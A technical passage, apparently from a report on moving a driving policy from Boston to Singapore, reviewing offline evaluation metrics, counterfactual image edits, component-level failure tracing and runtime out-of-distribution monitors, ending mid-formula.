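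*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) develops such estimates for any fixed predictor and any loss, including when some source outcomes are missing. Driving logs are missing outcomes when a person takes over, because nobody finds out how the policy's own plan would have ended.

### Errors weighted by uncertainty

If the company has logs of human driving in Singapore, it can measure the policy's open-loop error there instead of predicting it. But a large error on an empty road may matter less than a small one at a busy junction. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, 2025) try to give more weight to situations likely to cause trouble in closed-loop driving.

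They run the policy several times on each frame with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The variance of the resulting outputs, uᵢ, measures the policy's uncertainty about frame i. The uncertainty-weighted error (UWE) is

UWE = Σₜ βₜ × average over frames of uᵢ^γ × Lₜ(aᵢ, πᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the expert's action and πᵢ is the policy's. Each Lₜ is an error measure, such as the absolute or squared difference, and βₜ is its weight. The exponent γ controls how strongly uncertainty affects the result. Suppose uᵢ is 0.01 on a straight road and 0.09 at a junction, with γ = 1 and one error measure with weight 1. An error of 0.2 on the road and none at the junction gives a UWE of 0.001. Swapping the two errors raises the UWE to 0.009, although the unweighted average error is 0.1 in both cases.

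Aich and colleagues compared UWE with closed-loop performance in CARLA for 82 variants of TransFuser, which differed in encoder, sensor inputs, length of training and amount of dropout. Each variant drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The team measured performance with the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of each route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions.

UWE had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Two measures that an earlier team had designed to predict success in simpler CARLA tests reached 0.56 and 0.22. When Aich and colleagues estimated uncertainty with several separately trained networks instead of dropout, UWE's correlation rose to 0.80.

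The 13 per cent improvement in correlation makes the predictions only slightly more accurate. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in Driving Scores that a straight line accounts for, rises from 37 to 48 per cent. The remaining 52 per cent could come from how errors build up, how other road users react, or chance differences between runs. If the models' Driving Scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical prediction error would fall from 11.9 to 10.9 points.

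If the 82 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.69 correlation would be about 0.56 to 0.79, but many of them are variants of the same training run, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Some of the weaker models were made by adding dropout while driving, which might also raise the uncertainty that UWE measures. That could strengthen the correlation without making UWE better at predicting failures of ordinary policies.

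The team then tested small vehicles. Indoors, with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, uncertainty-weighted action error had the highest correlation with all five closed-loop measures. Outdoors, they drove a remote-controlled car along a pedestrian walkway with uneven paving and changing weather. The weighted error had the highest correlation with the success rate there, but the plain action error had a higher correlation with the Driving Score. Aich and colleagues leave tests on full-size vehicles in complex urban traffic to future work.

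These experiments compare many models on the same routes, so they support using UWE to choose among policies. To predict the target score from a UWE measured in Singapore, the company would need a fitted relationship between UWE and driving performance, and a reason to expect that relationship to hold there.

### The gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores

Even a perfect prediction of open-loop error would not give the closed-loop score, because an error made while driving can make later errors more likely. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people, gives a simple model of this effect. The robot's chance of an error at each step starts at ε, and each error raises it by k. With ε = k = 0.02, an offline test of 100 steps would show 2 errors on average. In closed loop, the expected number is ε((1 + k)¹⁰⁰ − 1)/k, or about 6.2.

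*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results to see how well open-loop scores predict the Driving Score in Bench2Drive. For seven planners, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the Driving Score and the average distance from the recorded path. The seven pairs of values printed in the paper give −0.14 instead, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. *DriveE2E* (2025) found a similar mismatch among five planners. The planner with the smallest distance error was not the best in closed loop, although the one with the largest error was the worst.

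The PDMS was a much better predictor. Its rank correlation with the Driving Score was 0.90 across eight planners, but its predictions can still be far off. Predicting each planner's Driving Score from a straight line fitted to the other seven gives results that are off by 7.1 points on average. For a new planner with a PDMS of 89, the 95 per cent prediction interval would run from about 50 to 88.

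The prediction is furthest off for SafeDrive, which has the best collision and drivable-area scores of the eight planners. The line fitted to the other planners predicts a Driving Score of 81.7, but SafeDrive scored only 66.8. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for slow driving, but they also explain that the scoring protocol used for these results reports slow driving separately, without reducing the Driving Score. They also suggest, more plausibly, that a very cautious planner may fail to use gaps in traffic and get stuck. The four-second PDMS test wouldn't reveal this.

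They also found that progress along the route predicted the Driving Score better than avoiding collisions did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. Eight planners are too few to establish that difference, since the approximate 95 per cent interval for the collision correlation alone runs from −0.4 to 0.9. All eight also scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so the weaker correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

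A company usually wants to compare versions of its own policy, not eight different designs. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found that closed-loop failures fall predictably as open-loop loss falls within one family of models, but that this relationship does not hold across families. High correlations across designs don't necessarily hold among variants of one design either. In Aich and colleagues' experiment with TransFuser variants, PDMS predicted the Driving Score less well than UWE did.

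Some newer methods estimate closed-loop results without a conventional simulator. One of them, off-policy evaluation, uses logs of one policy's actions and their consequences to estimate how well another policy would do. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that this method can help choose between policies but can't validate behaviour that the logs don't cover. For a policy trained in Boston and moved to Singapore, the missing behaviour would include most recoveries from drifting out of its lane.

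*SC3-Eval* (2026) describes a system that runs robot policies inside generated video. On familiar tasks, its closed-loop scores correlated at 0.984 with the policies' real performance. On unfamiliar tasks, evaluators of this kind generally became less accurate, especially in closed loop. For a move to Singapore, the company would therefore have to check both the policy and the video model in new cities. It would need real closed-loop results from several of them, and could then hold out one city at a time and measure the prediction error.

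## Finding which differences change the policy's behaviour

A predicted loss of 16 points in Singapore might be caused by darkness, left-hand traffic, unfamiliar buses or poor grip. Each would need a different remedy, so an engineer can't decide what to fix from the prediction alone. An overall domain distance is a poor guide to the cause, because a large visual difference may not affect the policy's plans while a small one changes them.

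In *Drive&Gen*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found examples of both. The team, mostly from Waymo, built a model that generates driving video from a road map, the positions of other road users, the time of day and the weather. It can therefore produce roughly the same traffic scene by day and at night. They compared 5,000 generated videos with real ones and ran a planner on them.

| Generated video | Fréchet distance from real video | Average plan error over 5 seconds |
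|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the recording | 39.9 | 0.86 m |
| Rain | 151.3 | 0.87 m |
| Night | 493.4 | 0.88 m |
| No information on other road users' positions | 39.0 | 1.12 m |

Changing the scene to night made the distance 12 times as large but raised the plan error by only 2 per cent. When the model wasn't given the positions of other road users, it put cars in the wrong places. This hardly changed the distance but raised the plan error by 31 per cent. Some of that increase may reflect sensible planning, because plan error is measured against the path of a human driver who faced different traffic. The small effect of night may not apply to every policy, because this planner also receives the car's past positions and speeds, which stay the same when the video changes.

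Image distances can be more useful for judging perception alone. In *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested object detectors and a mapping model on real images and simulated versions of them. Two image measures, including the Fréchet distance, were strong indicators of the gap between real and simulated data. But a planner may produce the same path even if its detector performs somewhat worse.

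### Changing one thing at a time

To find which differences change the policy's behaviour, an analyst lists the differences between the two environments and creates pairs of inputs that differ in only one of these ways. The analyst runs the policy on both inputs in a pair and compares the plans. Some differences should change the plan, so the analyst has to decide for each pair whether the correct plan changes, and in which direction. Keeping the same path is fine if only the trees differ, but the policy has failed if it stays on the right when traffic has switched to the left.

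*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) varied five factors in closed-loop simulation: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, time of day and the kind of road user present. Moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each reduced performance by 31 per cent on average across the policies tested. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10 per cent, and rain reduced it by 7 per cent.

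These effects don't simply add up. One policy, trained on rural roads on dry summer days, scored 100 per cent under those conditions, 92.1 per cent at night and 60.6 per cent on urban roads by day. If the two losses added together, the policy would have scored 52.7 per cent on urban roads at night, but it scored 84.8. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges visible again. However, their simulator builds its scenes from recorded drives, so the day and night tests may also have used different roads. A company that wants to operate in Singapore on rainy nights should test rain and darkness together as well as separately.

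Editing a recorded frame can change one object while keeping the road the same. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes a set of street images in which a program removes one object at a time and fills the gap with realistic background. Earlier studies sometimes covered objects with black patches, but a policy may react to the patch itself because it looks unlike anything in the training data.

### The Check-Up

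Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used edited frames to test six publicly released policies in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. Their procedure, the Check-Up, takes real frames that show a pedestrian in or near the car's path and makes two edited versions of each.

In one version, a program removes the pedestrian. For the one policy that uses lidar, the team also deletes the lidar points on the pedestrian. In the other version, a night-style edit darkens the image, weakens its colours and adds a blue tint and noise. A pixel with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.45 × 0.5²·², or about 0.10, before the tint and noise. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5 per cent of the images after removal, and in 89.9 per cent of the night-style images.

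Each policy plans from all three versions. D(X, Y) is the average distance between plans X and Y over the next 2.5 seconds. The two displacement measures are

F = D(original, pedestrian removed)

I = D(original, night-style edit)

F is the change in the plan due to the pedestrian. I is the change due to an edit that Yang and colleagues think should make no difference. If a policy plans to drive straight ahead at 6 m/s with the pedestrian in the image and at 8 m/s without, F is 2.5 metres.

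The team built five tests based on these plans. One of them, **exposure**, is the median ratio of the planned distance to the distance the human driver covered, with a reference range of 0.8 to 1.2.

**Hazard sensitivity** measures how much safer the plan is when the pedestrian is in the image. It covers only cases that need a reaction, where the plan made without the pedestrian comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian's recorded path. The formula is

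HS = ¼ [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)]

Δ is the value for the original image minus the value with the pedestrian removed. A is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 if it doesn't. C is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. T is the fraction of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the clearance falls below 1 metre, or 1 if it never does. S is the average clearance, with values above 10 metres counted as 10.

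Suppose the plan made without the pedestrian comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian after 1.5 seconds and ends in a collision, so A = 0, C = 0 and T = 0.6. The plan made with the pedestrian always stays at least 1 metre away, and its average clearance is 1 metre greater. HS is then ¼ (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.76), or 0.79, which is above the team's reference minimum of 0.15.

**Scaling** is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and the deceleration needed to stop in time. A positive value means the policy gains more safety in more dangerous situations.

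**Specificity** measures how little the plan depends on a pedestrian who requires no reaction. It equals exp(−F / 0.5 m), where F is how far the plan moves when the pedestrian is removed. It is 1 if the plan doesn't change, and falls to the reference minimum of 0.8 if the plan moves by 11 centimetres. A policy that ignores all pedestrians would also score 1, so specificity is only meaningful alongside hazard sensitivity.

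**The lighting exam** divides the average F by the average I. The result should be above 1 if the pedestrian affects the plan more than the night-style edit does.

The next table gives the results on nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are driving policies built on a model trained on images and text. The last column gives the share of plans that hit the pedestrian at an input speed of 8 m/s, with the pedestrian in the image and with the pedestrian removed.

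| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting | Collisions, present / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6 / 9.2% |
| Latent TransFuser | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9 / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1 / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5 / 36.6% |
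| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1 / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2 / 11.2% |
| Human driver | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.13 | – | – | – |

The pedestrian's presence made little difference to any policy. Hazard sensitivity was at most 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the human drivers' recorded paths, and the collision rate changed by less than 4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how far a policy plans to drive. That fits SimLingo, which plans to drive more than twice as far as the human drivers did and collides most often. But AutoVLA collides almost three times as often as Alpamayo-1.5, even though the two plan similar distances.

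### How often the policies avoided a pedestrian

Yang and colleagues also examined 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres on average and increased the average clearance by at least as much. Driving 0.4 m/s slower throughout would meet the first condition. Where they had a night-style plan for comparison, F also had to exceed I.

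The car was stationary in most of these recordings, so the right plan was often to remain stopped. The team therefore also ran each scene with the input speed set to 4 and 8 m/s. Across all six policies and three speeds, a pedestrian lay on the planned path in 787 cases. The policy genuinely avoided the pedestrian in only 15 of them, or 1.9 per cent.

The artificial speeds may have lowered this figure. An image sequence recorded from a stationary car doesn't match an input speed of 8 m/s, and policies that use several frames could respond to the mismatch. But the result was similar at the recorded speeds alone, with one genuine avoidance in 53 cases.

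All the plans are also open-loop, whereas a moving car replans continually, so a policy that hasn't yet responded to a pedestrian may still brake a moment later. The 1.9 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how often these policies would give way on the road, but it does show that a good score on these frames is weak evidence that a policy responds to pedestrians.

The removal edit has weaknesses too. The policy could keep responding to traces of the pedestrian, such as a shadow, which would make F too small. The filled-in background could also change the plan by itself. When the team pasted similar patches onto empty road, the patches produced 5 to 17 per cent of the removal effect.

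### What the lighting exam measures

Removing the pedestrian changed every policy's plan less (F) than the night-style edit did (I), so all six failed the lighting exam. The ratio F/I is hard to interpret on its own. A policy that correctly ignores a pedestrian who isn't in the way will have a small F, which lowers the ratio. A stronger night-style edit would probably increase I and lower the ratio too. A large I isn't always a fault, because careful drivers slow down in the dark.

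The direction of the change is more informative. With the night-style edit, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37 per cent faster, SimLingo 16 per cent faster and Latent TransFuser 12 per cent faster. Their plans also passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. A company would have good reason to treat those changes as harmful. DiffusionDriveV2, the policy with lidar, slowed by 8 per cent and kept slightly more distance. The edit only applies a formula to daytime images and doesn't add headlights or glare, so the company would still need real night recordings to confirm either result.

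### From Boston to Singapore

The team then tested whether a diagnosis made in Boston still held in Singapore. They wrote seven predictions based on 88 Boston frames, each with a pass criterion, before computing any results for 148 Singapore frames. The test covers five policies because Alpamayo-1.5 replaced an earlier model after the team had written the predictions.

Four predictions held:

- The night-style edit moved every policy's plan more than the pedestrian did.
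- The policies kept nearly the same order on exposure, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- The order on specificity was similar, with SimLingo again last. The rank correlation of 0.60 only just met the criterion, and a random order would meet both conditions about 9 per cent of the time.
- SimLingo collided most, and its collision rate was almost the same with and without the pedestrian.

The other three predictions failed. Only 60 per cent of the exam scores in Singapore fell within their Boston confidence intervals, below the 70 per cent the team had required. Hazard sensitivity was still low, but the team could not rule out a value above 0.15 for two policies. The last failed prediction concerned the angle between the changes that the two edits cause, and the correlation was strongly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A company could therefore expect a Boston check-up to give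 a rough ranking of policies for Singapore, but not to predict their scores there.

In an exploratory analysis, Yang and colleagues compared several rankings of the policies with how often each policy's plans stayed at least 1.5 seconds from pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. The rank correlation was 0.09 for the NAVSIM leaderboard score, 0.43 for open-loop error on nuScenes and 0.83 for specificity in Boston.

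Specificity had the highest correlation of the five exams, at 0.83, but with only six policies the p-value is about 0.06, before any correction for picking the best exam. Part of the correlation comes from SimLingo, which ranked last on both measures. Without SimLingo, it falls to 0.70. A simpler measure that needs no edited images, the rate of collisions with pedestrians in open-loop plans, had a correlation of 0.81, almost as high. The outcome also comes from open-loop plans and favours policies that plan to drive short distances, so the analysis doesn't show that specificity predicts safe driving.

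### How many frames a diagnosis needs

To estimate how many frames each exam needs, Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from the 170 frames that all six policies shared. The lighting result needed at most 14 frames for every policy. For the four policies whose planned distance differed clearly from the human's, 51 frames were enough to show the difference. Showing that hazard sensitivity differed from zero would take between 57 and 1,326 frames for most policies, though the larger figures are extrapolations beyond the available data.

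Measuring hazard sensitivity takes more frames because few frames require a reaction. Instead of just recording more traffic, a company should look for frames in which the policy's plan with the pedestrian removed would bring the car too close to that pedestrian. It should also take these frames from many drives, because frames from the same drive aren't independent.

Some VLA models write a reason for each manoeuvre, which could help engineers diagnose them if the reasons affected the plan. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the meaning of the text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of rewording it. Across four models, this changed the plans much less than blanking out the cameras did. If a model writes that it is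 slowing for a pedestrian, an engineer still has to remove the pedestrian and see whether the plan changes.

### Tracing the loss to a component

Editing images can show which visible differences affect a policy, but not whether a failure comes from perception, planning or the vehicle's motion. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into six components, including perception, actuation (steering, braking and vehicle dynamics) and the computer that runs the driving software. An engineer can test a suspected component by changing only that component and checking whether the failures disappear.

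Balakrishnan, Lee and colleagues took this approach in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They trained a policy for high-level driving decisions in WiseMove, a fast two-dimensional simulator, and moved it to WiseSim, a detailed simulator that reproduces the dynamics and software of their real vehicle. Perception errors in WiseSim contributed more to the transfer problem than any other factor they examined.

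The team then added a crude model of those errors to WiseMove and trained a policy there. The policy performed better in WiseSim than a carefully written set of rules. Randomising other features of the training environment improved it again, and failures due to perception errors fell from 10 to 2.75 per cent. The final policy relied less on measured speed than the rules did. In the thesis *Closing the Modelling Gap*, Balakrishnan explains that the speed measurement was unreliable in the target simulator. Both environments were simulated, so the study can't reveal problems that WiseSim leaves out.

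Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small physical car on indoor tracks and replaced the simulated parts of the test with real ones in stages. The table shows the number of failed runs.

| System and track | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles added to real sensor data | Fully real |
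|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult track, using the real car's motion didn't reduce the camera system's failures, but using real images eliminated them, so the simulated images were the likely cause. In the new room, the error was reversed, and failures that occurred in reality did not appear in the simulator.

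For the lidar system, Lambertenghi and colleagues also bypassed perception by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, compared with four of eight before. Eight runs of each kind are too few to rule out chance, but the difference between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Both results suggest that perception caused the failures.

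With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30 per cent farther than the real car, and its left turns were 45 per cent tighter. These errors in dynamics mattered less than differences in perception on a small track at walking pace, but they could matter much more for a full-size car braking from 50 km/h on wet asphalt. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most research on domain shift in driving concerns perception. To test for dynamics shift, a company could give the car the same steering and braking commands on dry and wet closed tracks, at the speeds in its ODD, and measure how its motion differs.

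## Detecting unfamiliar situations while driving

Edited frames and simulated tests cover only differences that someone thought of in advance. In Singapore, the policy may meet others, such as a fallen tree across one lane. A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the policy, scores each new input and raises an alarm if the score is too high. Many monitors use an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Unlike a distance between whole datasets, this score must be informative about a single frame or a few seconds of driving, and it must be available while there is still time to react.

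### Building a monitor

An engineer building a monitor must choose a score, set a threshold using drives that went normally, decide how to combine successive frames, and choose what the vehicle does after an alarm. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor that covers the first three steps.

SelfOracle's score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on images of normal driving, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x′:

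e = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

W and H are the image's width and height, and C is the number of colour channels.

To set the threshold, the team fits a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and chooses an acceptable false alarm rate ε. The threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution, so a share ε of normal scores should lie above θ. In the paper's example, the fitted distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average score of 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for ε = 0.05 and 0.065 for ε = 0.01. The team fits the distribution to scores on training images. An autoencoder usually rebuilds those better than new images of the same roads, so it is safer to calibrate the threshold on held-out drives.

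A single odd frame, perhaps from a flash of sunlight, rarely affects the drive. SelfOracle therefore averages the scores of the last k frames and compares the average with the threshold θ.

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle with three driving networks on three tracks in the Udacity simulator, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog. A warning counted only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of these failures, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions.

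When conditions change, a threshold may no longer give the intended rate of false alarms. In tests of one driving network with one type of autoencoder, a monitor with ε = 0.05 raised false alarms in 4.2 per cent of three-second windows in normal conditions, close to the intended rate. In the new conditions, it gave warning in 149 of the 196 windows that preceded a failure, but it also raised false alarms in 304 (13.4 per cent) of the other windows. Bad weather raised the score even when the network was driving well. Setting ε to 0.01 reduced the false alarms to 183, but the monitor then caught only 107 of the 196 failures.

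The team computed these results from recordings, so the results don't show whether responding to the alarm would have prevented a crash. The test changed the weather on tracks used to train the networks, so its results are easier to interpret than those from new roads, where the scenery and the weather would both affect the score.

### Distance to the training features

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports the main criticism of SelfOracle, that its autoencoder and the driving network share only their training data. An engineer can avoid this weakness by computing the score from the driving network's own features.

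The Mahalanobis distance is a common score for features. The engineer computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training images' features. For a new image x with features f(x), the score is

M(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A frame 2 units from the mean scores 1 if it deviates along the first feature and 16 if along the second.

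When a score combines many features, one unusual value can be hard to detect. If a network produces 256 normally distributed features, familiar frames score 256 on average, with a standard deviation of about 23. A frame that is five standard deviations from the mean on one feature and ordinary on the rest scores about 280, well within the normal range.

In *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues (2020) tested this score on real driving images. They trained a separate network to tell every training image from every other, which places similar-looking images close together in a space of 256 features. They trained it on 11,000 daytime, clear-weather frames from BDD100k, an American driving dataset.

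New clear daytime frames from the same dataset scored lowest and night frames highest. Frames from KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany, scored lower than American frames with cloud, rain, fog or snow. An autoencoder barely separated any of these groups. The order is reasonable for a measure of appearance, but a monitor trained in Boston might therefore raise more alarms on a wet day at home than on a dry day in Singapore.

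The team also examined whether the score reflects how well another network performs. They trained SegNet, which labels each pixel by object type, on 729 clear daytime images and tested it on 100 more daytime images and 115 night images. Night images had higher scores and larger labelling errors, but the errors varied widely among images with similar scores. If scores and errors are linked mostly because both are higher at night, the score would be little help in choosing which night images to distrust.

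### Disagreement and gradients

Another approach is to train several copies of a policy from different random starting points and measure how much their plans disagree. If τₘ is the plan of copy m and τ̄ is the average plan, the score is

u(x) = average over copies of ‖τₘ(x) − τ̄(x)‖²

For instance, if four copies plan to end at the same point and the fifth plans to end 2.5 metres to the left, the score for the end point is 1 square metre. The copies should agree where the training data determine the plan and may disagree elsewhere. But they all learn from the same recordings, so five copies trained in Boston would probably all keep right on an unmarked street in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and the score would be close to 0.

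De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, propose a score for networks that predict where other road users will go. Such a network receives a few seconds of a vehicle's past movement and information about the scene. To measure the network's error directly, the monitor would have to wait for the future to happen. The team instead uses a forecast that it can check immediately:

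1. Split the recorded past into an earlier and a later half.
2. Run the existing encoder on the earlier half without changing the encoder.
3. Use an additional decoder, trained for this purpose, to predict the later half as a probability distribution.
4. Compute the loss L = −log p, where p is the probability density that the decoder gave to what actually happened.
5. Compute the gradient of L with respect to h, the input to the decoder's last layer. The score is its length, S = ‖∇ₕL‖₂.

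A high score means that a small change in the network's internal representation would change the loss a lot. The table gives results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case the monitor should detect scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The last column shows the best result among the other methods in each comparison.

| Data | What the monitor should detect | Gradient score | Best other method |
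|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Unseen cities and weather | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse | Right turns, removed from training | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse | Left turns, removed from training | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Argoverse | High speeds, removed from training | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Highway simulator, merge | Collision one second later | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Highway simulator, intersection | Collision one second later | 96.1% | 67.9% |
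| Highway simulator, roundabout | Collision one second later | 95.8% | 91.1% |

The Shifts test most resembles a move to Singapore, because its test data include two cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, that are not in the training data. On this test, two ensembles of five networks scored 50.9 and 52.1 per cent, no better than single networks of the same types. The loss L itself scored 51.0 per cent, so nearly all the useful information was in the gradient.

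Even an AUROC of 71.0 per cent is low for an alarm. If familiar and unfamiliar scenes had normally distributed scores with the same spread, a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 per cent of familiar scenes would catch about 6 per cent of unfamiliar ones at that AUROC, and about 57 per cent at an AUROC of 96.1 per cent.

On Argoverse, the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had lower gradient scores than the familiar ones, which De Vita and colleagues attribute to poor training after they removed so much data. An alarm triggered by high scores would miss those manoeuvres. A company can't know whether scores will rise or fall in a new city until it has examples from that city.

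For the Highway tests, the team trained a planner by reinforcement learning and fitted the monitor to 10,000 collision-free episodes. They then ran the monitor while the planner drove 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. Computing the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds, fast enough for use in a vehicle. However, the high AUROC values come from the same simulator the monitor was fitted on, and half of the test episodes ended in a collision, a far higher share than in real driving.

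One second is also very little warning. A car at 50 km/h would be about 14 metres from a stationary obstacle one second before impact, which is roughly its stopping distance on dry asphalt if it braked at once. With the wet-road friction used earlier, it would still hit the obstacle at about 33 km/h.

### How many false alarms an hour

At 10 frames a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame means 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. A safety driver would stop taking such frequent alarms seriously, and a vehicle that braked at each one would be a hazard.

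Requiring several high scores in a row may prevent few false alarms, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of frames flags 360 an hour. If frames were independent, three false flags in a row would start at only one frame in a million, or about once in 28 hours. But if each false alarm lasts two seconds because an unusual lorry stays in view, the 360 frames form 18 separate alarms an hour, and a three-frame rule removes none of them.

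Requiring the signal to stay abnormal for longer removes more false alarms but delays the real ones. *OGAM* (2026), which monitors robots that follow instructions in everyday language, waits until its signal has been abnormal for three seconds. Across several policies, it detected 87 to 100 per cent of failures and wrongly stopped 3 to 5 per cent of successful runs. According to the paper, these observed rates do not establish a bound. A robot arm can often safely wait three seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time.

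The company should therefore set its target in alarms per hour and count them on complete held-out drives. It would need about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours.

### Unfamiliar situations and unsafe plans

As earlier examples showed, a familiar input can lead to an unsafe plan, and an unfamiliar input can lead to a safe one. The table shows what an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would do in each case.

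| | The policy's plan is safe | The policy's plan is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | It follows a car along a dry main road by day. No alarm is needed. | It turns into the right-hand half of an unmarked street. An OOD monitor stays silent. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | It keeps its distance from a lorry carrying a large festival dragon. An OOD monitor raises an unnecessary alarm. | It plans to drive into a flooded underpass. An OOD monitor raises a useful alarm. |

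*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, a task it calls out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs for which its answer is correct, so it changes with the model, even if the training data stay the same.

Their first objection to out-of-distribution (OOD) labels is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar inputs begin. One of their image classifiers was right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary test images. When they brightened the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. Any of these factors could serve as the boundary.

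The second objection applies even if everyone agrees on the boundary. Suppose a perfect OOD detector rejects every image brightened by a factor of 2 and accepts every original. The classifier is right on four-fifths of the images the detector rejects. If there are equal numbers of brightened and original images, the detector also misses the 24 per cent of the classifier's errors that occur on originals.

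Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector on 27 datasets with two network designs. The detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, and it missed more when the images were altered. They also compared six real monitors and found that ranking them by OOD labels gave a different order from ranking them by errors caught.

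They suggest that engineers can easily improve a monitor by fitting it without the training examples that the model gets wrong, so that it doesn't learn to treat those examples as normal. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while precision (the share of rejected answers that really were wrong) fell very slightly. A driving team could leave out Boston frames where the policy's plan was unsafe.

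These experiments used image classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft landing by camera, defines the scope more loosely as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. For a driving policy, a team could count a plan as acceptable if it stays in the drivable area and avoids collisions. Judging a monitor this way requires examples of failure, which are rare in the original environment and unavailable in Singapore before the policy drives there. Failures from a city held out of training are the obvious substitute.

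### Predicting failures with a guarantee

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) run a fixed policy in many environments, record whether each run fails, and train a second network to predict failure from recent sensor data (*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*). A prediction counts as correct if the network issues a warning before a failure, or issues none during a successful run.

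They then limit how often the predictor will be wrong in new environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

expected error ≤ training error + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

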